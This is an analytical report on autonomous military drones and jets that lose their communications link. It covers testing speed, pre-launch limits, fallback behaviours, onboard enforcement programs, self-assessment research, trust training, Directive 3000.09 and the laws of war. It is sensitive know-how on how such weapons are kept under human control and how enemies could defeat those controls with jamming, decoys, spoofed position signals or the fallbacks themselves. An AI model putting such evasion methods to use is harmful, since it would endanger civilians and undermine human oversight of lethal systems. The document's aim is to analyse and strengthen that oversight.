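Congress used the defence act for the 2026 financial year to require the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. Warren and Norcross argue that the Pentagon isn't doing so and have asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts.

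### The dispute over speed

Hegseth has defended the general approach by saying that the Pentagon means "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, it will accept more failed purchases so that troops spend less time without useful weapons. The best argument for this is that troops also die because of delays. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Jake Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died in Iraq and Afghanistan because of years of delay in supplying mine-resistant vehicles. He doesn't say how much of that delay was due to testing.

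Long testing doesn't guarantee a good result either. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew about a year after the Navy awarded the contract in 2012, but it wasn't cleared for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and the Navy decided to give up the aircraft in 2024. It spent longer in development and testing after its first flight than in approved service.

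Ukraine has taken the opposite approach. Approving an uncrewed system took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. Supporters of fielding in small steps argue that this also produces better evidence, because soldiers can try a few drones against real jamming, report what went wrong and receive an improved version, whereas a test range may be using outdated jammers. When Steckler asked about the risk that new equipment would fail, one Ukrainian soldier replied, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

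Steckler accepts that reasoning for cheap drones with human pilots, but not for complex autonomous systems. He notes that haste can endanger troops too, as when marines in Vietnam had to rely on M-16 rifles that were prone to failure. During the Second World War, B-29 bombers went into production before testing was complete, and engine problems destroyed more of them than the enemy did.

He therefore wants the Pentagon to modernise testing instead of removing it. Users could test cheap, narrow systems in the field, while complex ones would get closer scrutiny. The Pentagon would hire permanent red teams, expand its simulators and its large ranges at White Sands and Yuma, and create places where units can fly drones and crash them. GAO made similar recommendations in December 2025, including involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and collecting user feedback throughout. The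 Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five, but Warren and Norcross say it had acted on none by August 2026.

The two sides disagree partly about how quickly users would notice a fault. In a simple model, a test saves lives on balance if

chance of finding a serious fault × deaths the fault would cause before anyone noticed > deaths while waiting

Suppose a test takes three months, two soldiers die each month for lack of the drone, and the test has a 20 per cent chance of finding a serious fault. Six soldiers die during the wait. If the fault would kill 50 people before anyone noticed, the test saves ten lives on average and is worth the delay. If troops would notice after five deaths, it saves only one on average, and the army should field the drone and watch it closely.

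The Ukrainian soldier is describing equipment whose failures its users can see, but a drone out of contact can often fail without their knowing. The people killed by its mistakes also have no control over whether it stays in use. The case for learning in combat is therefore weakest for the machines that operate with the least supervision.

A military could still field such a machine gradually without letting it attack on its own. Operators would choose every target over a working link while the software recorded which vehicle it would have chosen. After several hundred missions, testers would know how often the two choices differed and could investigate which had been wrong. This would test target selection against a real enemy at little extra risk, although the comparison would stop whenever jamming cut the link. A reconnaissance drone that flies home could bring back a recording of what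 it saw and chose after losing the link, but an attack drone that destroys itself could not.

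## How can design and training bring trust to the right level?

Trust can match a machine's reliability by accident. A commander who likes an aircraft's display might trust the aircraft as much as its reliability warrants, then trust it just as much after an update makes it less reliable. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter standard from research on automation, in which trust counts as calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Improving a machine or confining it to tasks it does well makes it more trustworthy, while a smoother display or a persuasive briefing may only lead people to trust it more.

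A hypothetical mission helps to tell them apart. An uncrewed jet with two missiles sets out to find a mobile air-defence radar in a 20-by-20-kilometre area. The search should take two hours, but jamming cuts the control link after one. This is close to what the US Air Force wants from its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* describes these jets as seeking out air-defence systems and engaging them with a pilot's authorisation. The Air Force stressed human oversight of weapon release when it announced a live-fire test in July 2026, so letting the jet choose and attack a target after losing its link would go beyond that.

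### Limits set before launch

Before launch, people can limit where and for how long the jet may attack, what it may attack, and how many times. The designer has to turn each limit into something the jet can measure. The commander chooses the values, and the operator checks that the jet has the right ones.

An area limit needs a margin for navigation error. If the jet's position estimate could be wrong by 2 kilometres, the jet has to treat the boundary as 2 kilometres further in on every side. This shrinks a square of 20 kilometres a side to one of 16 kilometres a side, or 64 per cent of the original area. Better navigation would let the commander use more of the area without increasing the risk of an attack outside it.

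The jet's permission to attack should expire before its flight ends. Suppose the commander's latest report shows no friendly or civilian vehicles within 20 kilometres of the area. Vehicles moving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach it in 30 minutes, so the permission could last 30 minutes and restart whenever a new report arrives over the link. Once the link fails, the jet could search for another hour but could attack for at most the first 30 minutes.

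The commander could also require both the target's radio emissions and its camera image to match this model of radar. Suppose the camera software recognises 90 per cent of real radars and wrongly flags 5 per cent of trucks, while the emissions check accepts 80 per cent of radars and 1 per cent of trucks. If the errors are independent, requiring both cuts the share of trucks flagged from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent, but also cuts the share of radars recognised from 90 to 72 per cent. The radar's crew can defeat the rule by switching off their transmitter, though the radar then can't guide missiles. A decoy that looks right and transmits the right signal would pass both checks.

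A jet limited to one attack can make at most one wrong attack, however bad its software is. But 20 jets with the same limit and software could make 20 wrong attacks. They can't count one another's attacks when they are out of contact, so the commander has to divide the total number of attacks allowed among them beforehand, perhaps by arming only five.

These limits make the jet more trustworthy by narrowing its task, not by improving the recognition software, and they cap the harm if it fails.

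### What the jet does when it loses its link

The commander also has to choose a fallback behaviour, which can be to abort, to keep searching, or to keep searching and attacking. Aborting means disarming the missiles and ending the flight, if necessary by crashing in an empty place.

| Fallback | Cost to the mission | Risk of a wrong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Leaves half the area unsearched | None |
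| Wait for the link | Uses fuel and time while the radar may move | None while it waits |
| Abort | Ends the search and may lose the jet | None, though the wreck could hurt someone |
| Continue, but hold fire | Finds the radar but can't destroy it | None |
| Continue and attack | Lowest | Highest |

Returning gives up a larger chance of finding the radar than it may seem. Suppose the radar is somewhere in the search area, is equally likely to be anywhere in it, and does not move, and that the jet's sensors detect it 80 per cent of the time when they pass over it. If the jet finds nothing in the first half of the area, there is an 83 per cent chance that the radar is in the second half, and a 67 per cent chance that the jet would find it by continuing. A jet that continues but holds fire keeps that chance and can report the radar's position when it returns, although the radar may have moved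 by the time another aircraft arrives.

A sensible plan for this mission would be for the jet to wait briefly where the link last worked, finish the search without attacking, and then return. Allowing it to attack would require evidence that it meets the much higher standard of reliability needed when nobody can correct it, and that people would die if the radar were left alone.

The enemy can exploit any fallback it discovers. If the jet always goes home when jammed, a jammer protects the radar as effectively as a missile would. If the jet always continues and attacks, the enemy can set out decoys beside a school and start jamming. If the jet always waits, the enemy decides how long it stays over enemy air defences.

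Friendly crews, on the other hand, need to know the fallback. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCAs. At a February panel, published as the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), he described a strike by 150 aircraft in which everyone has to trust an autonomous aircraft to stay in its assigned block of airspace and not fly through someone else's on its way home. The designer can meet both needs by fixing the route home and letting the commander change the rest for each mission.

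Continuing a mission after losing connectivity is easiest to defend when the aircraft isn't attacking anything. Shephard Media's *USAF makes strides in stealthy connectivity, hypersonics and use of AI* describes a US test in which an XQ-58A drone, meant to link two types of stealth fighter, lost connectivity after take-off but still flew semi-autonomously with the fighters.

Low confidence needs its own fallback because it can occur even when the link works perfectly. The jet might see a vehicle that could be the radar or a fuel truck. It can send the picture to the operator or, if it has no link, look again from another side and hold fire if the doubt remains. The commander can set the confidence needed for an attack, but a recognition score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that the software is right 95 per cent of the time. The designer has to check the scores against results, and their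 accuracy may change with the weather or the enemy's decoys.

### Checks and reports during the flight

A commander's limits on an autonomous jet work only if something on board enforces them. A separate program that can block an attack but can't start one can enforce them. Just before the jet fires a missile, the program checks its position, the time, the target and the number of missiles already fired against the limits. The designer can keep this program small enough to test thoroughly, which is much harder with the software that recognises targets.

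The Air Force's design for CCAs offers a place to put the limits. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, told the same panel that the Air Force separates flight software, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, from mission software, which does the tactical work of a pilot. One jet had switched between two companies' mission software in mid-flight. If the limits were kept outside the mission software, nobody could remove them by accident when changing tactics.

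The program also has to handle false position signals. It can compare the satellite position with those from the motion sensors and the camera's map match, and keep the missiles unarmed if the positions differ by more than the 2-kilometre margin. An enemy could then disarm the jet by sending false satellite signals. This is usually better than an attack on the wrong village, but it could be disastrous if the jet is protecting troops under fire.

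If the link returns for a few seconds, the jet can send a short report of its position, fuel, missiles fired, current fallback and confidence. With a code to prove that the message is genuine, this might take 200 bits, or two seconds on a link that carries 100 bits a second. A compressed picture of 50 kilobytes would take more than an hour. The operator could learn that the jet has classified something as the radar and could order it home, but wouldn't have a picture to check. The transmission might also reveal the jet's position, so the commander has to decide beforehand whether the jet should report at every chance or only when something has changed.

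### Can a machine judge its own competence?

A report like this is more useful if it includes a good estimate of the jet's chance of success. A robot can produce an estimate by simulating its task many times before it starts. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (2022) uses such simulations to estimate how likely the robot is to succeed and where it is most likely to fail. A commander who learned that most simulated failures happened in one valley could send the jet around it.

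Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether such estimates help people. The 155 participants, recruited online, each guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal and could switch between driving it and letting it drive itself. Craters ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants started each task with five bonus points and lost five for failing, three for giving up and 0.1 for every move they made themselves, which gave them a reason to rely on the robot when it was good enough.

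Before a task, the robot ran 100 simulations. Each run scored +100 for reaching the goal, −100 for falling into a crater and −1 for each move. The software weighted the scores by how often they occurred, then divided the positive total by the size of the negative total. Suppose 80 runs reach the goal in 20 moves, scoring 80 each, and 20 runs end in a crater after ten moves, scoring −110 each. The ratio is (0.8 × 80) / (0.2 × 110) = 64 / 22, or about 2.9. The software turned this ratio into one of five confidence statements, from "very bad" to "very good".

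The experimenters varied between participants whether the robot gave the calculated statement or a random one, and whether it drove well or made a random move half the time. Every participant also did some tasks with no report.

Teams failed less often when they had calculated reports than when they had none. They also gave up more often, perhaps because they could see from the reports which tasks were hard. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect is probably small. The paper gives its size as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the reported test result and number of tasks imply about 0.15. The analysis also treats tasks as independent, although each person did about eight.

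The robot's calculated confidence reports raised participants' stated trust in it only slightly, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Good driving raised stated trust a great deal. The reports did affect behavior, as participants drove more themselves when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence and let it drive more when the report was better.

They also tended to follow the reports, accurate or not. This is the most important finding for a military, because it means that a robot with a poor estimate of its own ability can make its operator's reliance worse. A display of the jet's confidence helps the commander only if the estimate is right. The robot in the experiment could estimate its ability easily because it simulated the same course it was about to drive.

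Conlon and colleagues recognised that an estimate made in advance can quickly become stale. Their follow-up method, in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), makes the robot repeat its simulations when events surprise it. The robot predicts what it should observe next and adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes less likely than the one it gets:

surprise index = total probability of all less likely outcomes

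A low index means a big surprise. Say the jet predicts it will reach its next waypoint in 60 seconds with a probability of 70 per cent, 70 seconds with 20 per cent, 80 seconds with 9 per cent and 90 seconds with 1 per cent. If it takes 70 seconds, the index is 0.10, the combined probability of the two less likely results. If it takes 80 seconds, the index is 0.01, because only the 90-second result was less likely. With a trigger of 0.05, the 80-second result would start a new round of simulations, but the 70-second result wouldn't. The new estimate can be better or worse than the old one.

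The designer has to choose the trigger carefully. If the jet checks once a second and ordinary noise sets off one check in 1,000, it will needlessly repeat its simulations three or four times an hour. A stricter trigger saves computing but may miss a real change.

The method performed better than simpler ones on a delivery task. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* then tested it in simulations and on real robots, and included a small demonstration with a human supervisor. The demonstration wasn't a controlled study, so it remains unclear how much the updates improve people's decisions. The method is also meant to help a supervisor decide when to take control, but the supervisor needs a communications link to do so. Without one, the jet would have to use the new estimate to trigger a fallback itself.

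All these estimates are weakest in unfamiliar conditions. If the jet's model of the world contains no inflatable radars, every simulation will treat anything that looks like a radar as a radar, so running a million simulations instead of 100 won't help. Measuring surprise doesn't solve the problem either, because it covers only the measurements the designer chose to check. An unexpected headwind shows up in the jet's speed, but a good decoy matches what the jet's model predicts for a real radar, because the enemy designed it to.

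As ARI warns, trained systems are unpredictable outside their training conditions, and that includes their estimates of their own competence.

Other researchers check the assumptions behind the estimate. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues) presents a method in which a robot monitors whether the assumptions built into its software hold and uses this to judge its performance before, during and after a task. For the jet, one assumption might be that the camera can see the ground. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second check on whether the first prediction is correct. This could catch some overconfident estimates, but the second check can also be wrong in conditions that neither its designers nor its data covered.

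An opinion piece in the Highland County Press proposes that whenever a system reports its confidence as a number, it should also state the conditions for which that number is valid, and that it should hand more of its authority to act back to a human when conditions move outside them. If the link is cut, the jet can't hand authority to a human, but it can still give up its permission to attack and keep only its permission to search, as long as it can tell that conditions have changed.

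### Learning from the flight afterwards

If the jet returns, people can review its records to make up for some of the supervision it lacked in flight. The records should include the sensor data, the score for each vehicle, the results of the limit checks and the software version. The jet should record the vehicles it rejected as well as those it flagged, since otherwise nobody would learn that it had flown past the radar. Saving one 100-kilobyte camera frame each second takes 720 megabytes over two hours, which fits on a small memory card. The designer should encrypt the records in case the enemy captures the jet.

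Pilots hold long debriefs after a mission. Jensen told the panel that a pilot can keep asking a wingman why until they find the root of a mistake, but that doing the same with software is hard. In early demonstrations, engineers had to search through code for the answer. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has since built ARCADE, a tool that lets pilots question an uncrewed aircraft's mission data as though its pilot were in the room. The laboratory delivered a prototype to Jensen's unit in early July. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot who helped develop ARCADE, says that pilots could find the answers in the raw data, but that the tool saves time when they have dozens of questions.

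ARCADE uses a large language model, which can invent facts. Andrew Heier, who leads the project, acknowledges that the tool has this problem and bias, as public chatbots do, and says that the team has made advances in dealing with both. A false answer that reads well could be worse than no answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people saw a language model's answers with explanations in different styles. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

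The same paper finds that explanations can help when they point out informative discrepancies. If the jet held fire near a real radar, a useful explanation would show that the camera score was high but the emissions check had failed, and would link to both records. The operator could then verify the explanation, the designer could look for the fault, and the commander could adjust the limits for the next mission.

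### Training with failures

Operators seldom see a reliable machine fail, so instructors have to stage failures in training. If an autonomous jet makes a serious mistake on one mission in 100, a trainee who flies 20 ordinary missions has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing one. Instructors can simulate a convincing decoy, a false position or a link that fails just after the operator approves a target. They should also tell trainees how often such problems really occur, because a trainee who sees a failure on every second mission could otherwise trust the machine too little.

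Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, argue that repeated experiments in real conditions teach people a machine's strengths, weaknesses and breaking points. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, surveyed 12 people with military backgrounds about a simulator for research on training human-AI teams. The survey supports varying task uncertainty and the pressure on operators, though all 12 worked for the company building the simulator. The paper also reproduces a research plan by the US National Academies, which placed training to calibrate people's expectations of autonomous teammates six to ten years ahead.

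Defense News (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July 2026 that people must "accumulate a basis for trust over time". He considers simulators with a human in the cockpit the best way to learn to use CCAs, because pilots can complete more trials. In these simulations, pilots with CCAs were beating those without them and losing no crewed fighters. Kendall also worried that the Air Force would use early setbacks in exercises as an excuse to retreat.

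A few bad exercises are not a good reason to abandon CCAs, but they can reveal faults, and a military that has decided in advance to push ahead may explain those faults away. The simulated victories are a reason to expect CCAs to be useful, as long as the simulated enemy behaves like the real one. Pilots who have only won with CCAs may still know little about when the aircraft fail.

Helfrich told the panel that when pilots first tried the CCA controls, they wanted every piece of information and control over every small action. After seeing the jets perform hundreds of times in the virtual environment, they asked to see less and gave broader instructions, like plays in a team sport. This suits busy pilots and could prepare them for a jet that they can't steer, but it can also lead them to stop noticing errors. Helfrich said that the software had behaved in flight as it had in simulation,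 though engineers were still learning to account for wind. That is encouraging, but jamming may cause larger differences between flight and simulation than wind does.

Exercises can add some of what simulators lack. A Department of Defense page describes an exercise in which operators used CCAs outside the usual test environment while official testers collected data. Crews can learn from the same flights that testers use to evaluate the aircraft, provided the testers report failures as prominently as successes.

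Software updates make training harder because an operator's experience may be with an older version of the machine. Kendall recalled flying in an F-16 modified with AI, whose testers could collect data in flight, run a million simulations overnight, adjust the software and fly again the next day. Jensen hopes CCA crews will eventually get overnight fixes too. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, said "We're not there yet" about training people to keep up with such changes.

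For the radar mission, every update should come with a short description of the changes and a few simulated missions that show them. If new software spots radars from further away but confuses them with cranes at dusk, the operator needs to see that mistake before the next evening flight. If the fallback behaviour changes, everyone who flies nearby would need to practise with it. When there is no time for that, the commander can keep the old version or allow the new one to do fewer things.

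Jensen also said that the control tablet, like a smartphone, shouldn't need a manual. Simple controls reduce mistakes and free the pilot's attention. But the pilot can't learn from them when the jet will misidentify a radar, and they could make the jet seem more dependable than it is.

General education about AI may help people trust it to the right degree. Defense One (2026) reports a study in which cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI. The cadets were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken chatbot, and more likely to check its confidence indicators. This fits the earlier finding that the best-informed people are not the most prone to automation bias. But cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their lessons, and checking a confidence indicator helps only if the indicator is accurate.

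### More trusted or more trustworthy?

Some training aims directly at trust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) suggests surveying a team's trust in its robots before a mission, using "trust priming" to create a basic level of trust, and agreeing in advance how much autonomy the robots will have in different situations. The survey could identify a crew that is about to ignore a good machine, and agreeing on autonomy beforehand is essential when the communications link may fail. But the paper would let the team's trust influence how much autonomy the robots get. Since a crew's confidence doesn't make a machine safer, decisions about the autonomy of a machine out of contact should be based first on evidence of its reliability.

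A military could test whether training calibrates trust by giving crews two versions of the jet in a simulator, one good and one secretly made worse. Researchers usually study trust this way, varying a system's trustworthiness and measuring reliance, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, and the CAE simulator experiment used a similar method. Suppose untrained crews launch the good version 60 per cent of the time and the bad one 40 per cent. If training raises those figures to 80 and 60, it has only made crews trust the jet more. A change to 80 and 20 would show that crews had learned to tell the two versions apart.

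An organisation that wants to measure trustworthiness could easily measure trust instead. An article in War on the Rocks argues that if operators define trustworthiness, the measure becomes how widely people adopt a system, and the Pentagon would then invest in better interfaces, field testing and performance in poor conditions. If engineers define it, the result may be elegant and secure systems that are brittle in use. Operators are right to demand field testing, but adoption shows whether people trust a system, not whether they should. The Patriot, for example, would have scored highly on adoption shortly before its crews shot down the Tornado.

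### Daniels's recommendations and the lessons from business

Daniels recommends four main steps for the US military:

- clarify who has authority over an AI system at each stage of its life
- create faster feedback between companies and the troops who use their products
- test and red-team AI against battlefield conditions that were missing from its training
- use professional military education to prepare troops to use AI with "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt"

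The third step does most to make the jet more trustworthy, provided that engineers fix what the testers find or commanders restrict its use. Steckler (2026) also calls for red teams, along with clear minimum requirements for new systems. Clear authority matters for the radar mission because someone has to decide who may change a limit or install an update the night before a flight. Faster feedback can improve both the machine and its users' understanding of it, but users will have little to report if the jet doesn't return.

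The fourth step's claim that confidence must be earned is right, but its treatment of doubt as the main problem is less convincing. Some F-16 pilots did not want a system that could save them because they reflexively doubted it, but the Patriot crews of 2003 should have doubted theirs more. Military education should teach officers to recognise both excessive and insufficient doubt, and to accept that refusing to launch is sometimes correct.

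Daniels also draws on John Deere, which makes tractors that can work without a driver, and the carmaker Tesla. Both had to earn users' trust in autonomous machines, and Daniels sees valuable lessons in how companies introduce such functions and use customers' feedback in later updates. A military could do the same by letting crews use the jet for reconnaissance first, collecting their complaints and explaining each update.

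The evidence behind commercial users' trust is harder to copy. A farmer works the same fields every year and can see a crooked row, and a Tesla driver notices a bad turn at once and can often correct it. The operator of a jet that is out of contact doesn't get such frequent, visible feedback. A tractor that meets something it doesn't recognise can also usually stop and wait for help without much harm, which a jet above enemy air defences can't do.

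They also face no enemy. An article carried by Ubiratã Online mentions an experiment in which attackers used stickers on a test track to trick a Tesla into swerving. Few people have a reason to do this on ordinary roads, so a long record of safe driving is still useful evidence about the next journey. An enemy would have a reason to look for such tricks and save the best ones for a war. Heather Penney, who moderated the CCA panel, raised this possibility when she asked how the jets would adapt to an adversary's "war reserve modes", ways of operating that a military keeps hidden in peacetime. Years of successful exercises could therefore give crews well-founded trust in the jet, but that trust would not cover anything the enemy first uses when fighting begins.

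## What do the rules allow once contact is lost, and what limits are proposed?

Even a well-tested machine with a well-trained crew needs permission to attack. In the United States, that permission depends mainly on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version dates from January 2023. The directive doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. It has no separate rule for weapons that lose their control link, so more general requirements determine what they may do.

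### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on where a weapon operates. The wording also doesn't specify when a person must exercise that judgement. Someone who picks a search area, sets a time limit and launches a drone has exercised some judgement, and the officials who review the weapon have to decide whether it is enough.

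The closest thing to a rule on lost contact requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the period, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. A jammed weapon can't get that input, so it must end the attack if it can't keep to its limits. But the rule doesn't require a weapon to stop just because it has lost its link. Suppose a drone has permission to attack within a set area for 30 minutes, and jamming cuts its link after ten. If officials approved it to select targets by itself, the rule doesn't stop it from attacking for the remaining 20 minutes.

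The original 2012 version explicitly required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles would not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen if communications were lost or degraded. The 2023 version omits that sentence. Much of its effect survives, because a weapon with any mode in which it is meant to choose its own targets no longer counts as purely semi-autonomous and normally needs senior approval. But designers now have to work out from the definitions what a jammed drone may do.

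The directive still lists poor communications as a cause of failure, and the services must design weapons to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. The directive gives no figure for that level, though it makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Testing must be realistic, account for an enemy who adapts, and meet a standard that reflects the possible consequences of a wrong attack. On that basis, a weapon that nobody can stop should face a harder test than the same weapon under supervision.

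The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. No one can do this over a jammed link, so limits built into the system would have to disengage or deactivate it.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Most weapons that can choose their own targets need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

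Several groups of weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The supervised weapons qualify for the exemption only if they select equipment, not people, as targets. The exemption also depends on how they are designed and used, and the directive doesn't specify whether it still applies if the link fails. This matters little for a gun wired to a ship's control room, but the exemption also covers networked defences some distance from the base they protect, and an enemy could jam their connection to the base.

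The directive excludes other systems, including unarmed vehicles and mines, so a reconnaissance drone can operate out of contact without approval under it. The exclusion of mines is harder to justify for the torpedo-like vehicles that the Defense Science Board proposed, which would wait at a chokepoint and choose which ships to attack. The directive might not apply to these vehicles if officials called them mobile mines.

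An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. An autonomous drone approved for places with light jamming might need new approval for places with heavy jamming. Someone has to decide which changes are substantial, and the question would come up constantly where engineers retrain recognition software every two weeks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the requirements for testing and human judgement.

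None of these requirements is a ban. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy and co-wrote the nine-country experiment on automation bias, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. According to a later Breaking Defense article, the 2023 rewrite added explanations, a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but no major new limits. Reviewers can reject a weapon, but they can also approve one that searches for targets while out of contact if the evidence satisfies them.

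Just Security believes the US military doesn't currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. It found no reports to the contrary, but it also found no official statement confirming this. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the reviews to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strictly the reviewers treat a lost communications link.

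### The order to revise it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year afterwards. As of early December 2026, no revised text appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one. Vincent's December report on the schedule for the Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't mention a revision, though the memo it describes is a single page on a different subject. The 2023 wording remains the best available guide.

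The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing, including standard test methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range. It also calls for all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

Controllability is difficult to maintain in a denied environment. The White House defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A drone that has lost its link does not meet that definition until contact returns. Read strictly, the memorandum would rule out weapons designed to attack while cut off. It more likely means that a system only has to be designed for control when a link exists. The revised directive could settle the question by stating what a weapon may do without a link.

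Although Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants tighter limits on autonomous attack, it welcomed the memorandum. In ARI's same-day statement, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco noted that the order would update military AI policies and expand technical talent. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine combat veteran, was more worried. In a June 12 letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths in countries that host American forces.

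Such countries might then close their bases or airspace to the United States. Senator Gallego argues that this gives an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon fielded in haste. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger, how it would prevent friendly fire, whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and who was responsible for limiting harm to civilians.

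The argument about bases is the most original part of the letter, and it applies especially to a lost link, which the letter doesn't discuss. An enemy could cause such an accident without taking control of the drone, by using a jammer and placing a decoy beside an allied village. The political damage could outweigh the military value of the original target, and a calculation about a single mission would leave that damage out.

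### A larger role for AI in choosing targets

Later in June, Bloomberg reported on a change to US targeting doctrine, the guidance staffs follow when they find, select and assign targets. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a summary from a Russian outlet that receives state funding, says Bloomberg reviewed internal documents and found that the Pentagon expects AI to have a more important role in targeting. The headline goes further and says the Pentagon will entrust the choice of targets to AI. It is weak evidence of a transfer of authority, because a more important role could mean much less than that, such as software that sorts images for a human analyst.

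A weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if software found its target, ranked it and recommended the attack before launch, as long as a person approved the attack. CSIS proposes treating such software as a weapon system in its own right, which would require officials to examine the source of a drone's target list as well as the drone.

### What the law of armed conflict asks of a commander

The law of armed conflict doesn't require a commander to be able to recall every weapon, and some weapons, such as artillery shells, can't be recalled. The law regulates the decision to attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the main duties. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts its core principles as binding.

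Commanders may direct attacks only at military targets, and must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm as far as feasible. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

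A commander who has lost contact with a weapon cannot carry out the duty to cancel its attack. Suppose a commander learns, 20 minutes after a drone has gone out of contact, that a column of refugees has entered its search area. One could argue that the commander breaks no rule, because the law requires only what is feasible. But the legal duty to take care in choosing weapons also applies to the commander's earlier choice of a weapon that might become impossible to stop. This argument is more persuasive when jamming was likely, because the commander then needed to set stricter limits before launch or use a different weapon.

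A drone sent to search for targets differs from a shell mainly in how long it is in the air. A civilian vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers less than 700 metres in the minute or so of a shell's flight, but 40 kilometres during an hour-long search. A commander who launches a drone to search for an hour is therefore making a judgement about people who may be nowhere near the area yet.

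Weighing civilian harm is harder too. A commander can estimate who is inside a known building before a strike, but doesn't know which vehicle a drone will pick in a large area, or who will be beside it. The average expected harm across the area could seem acceptable even if the area includes a market where any attack would be excessive. A cautious commander would exclude the market and limit attacks to places where the harm would be acceptable wherever the drone found its target.

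The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an honest mistake isn't necessarily a crime. That information includes test results. A commander who knew that a drone's software often mistook fuel trucks for launchers, and still sent it to a road full of fuel trucks, would struggle to argue that the mistake was unforeseeable. But responsibility can be unclear even when everyone acted in good faith. For example, if a swarm hunts for tanks after their formation has scattered, it is uncertain, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original target would be answerable for unlawful attacks on what the swarm found instead.

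States have sometimes written specific rules for weapons that escape control. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. The convention doesn't cover drones, but its principle fits a jammed drone well. The drone could carry on for a short, known time and would then have to make itself safe.

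### What governments have agreed

Talks on a treaty for autonomous weapons have moved slowly. States took up the subject in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, and later set up a group of experts that meets every year. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can block a text. The experts were still discussing draft text in 2025. According to Just Security, the talks had not achieved their main aims as of July 2026, partly because countries still disagreed about what a lethal autonomous weapon is.

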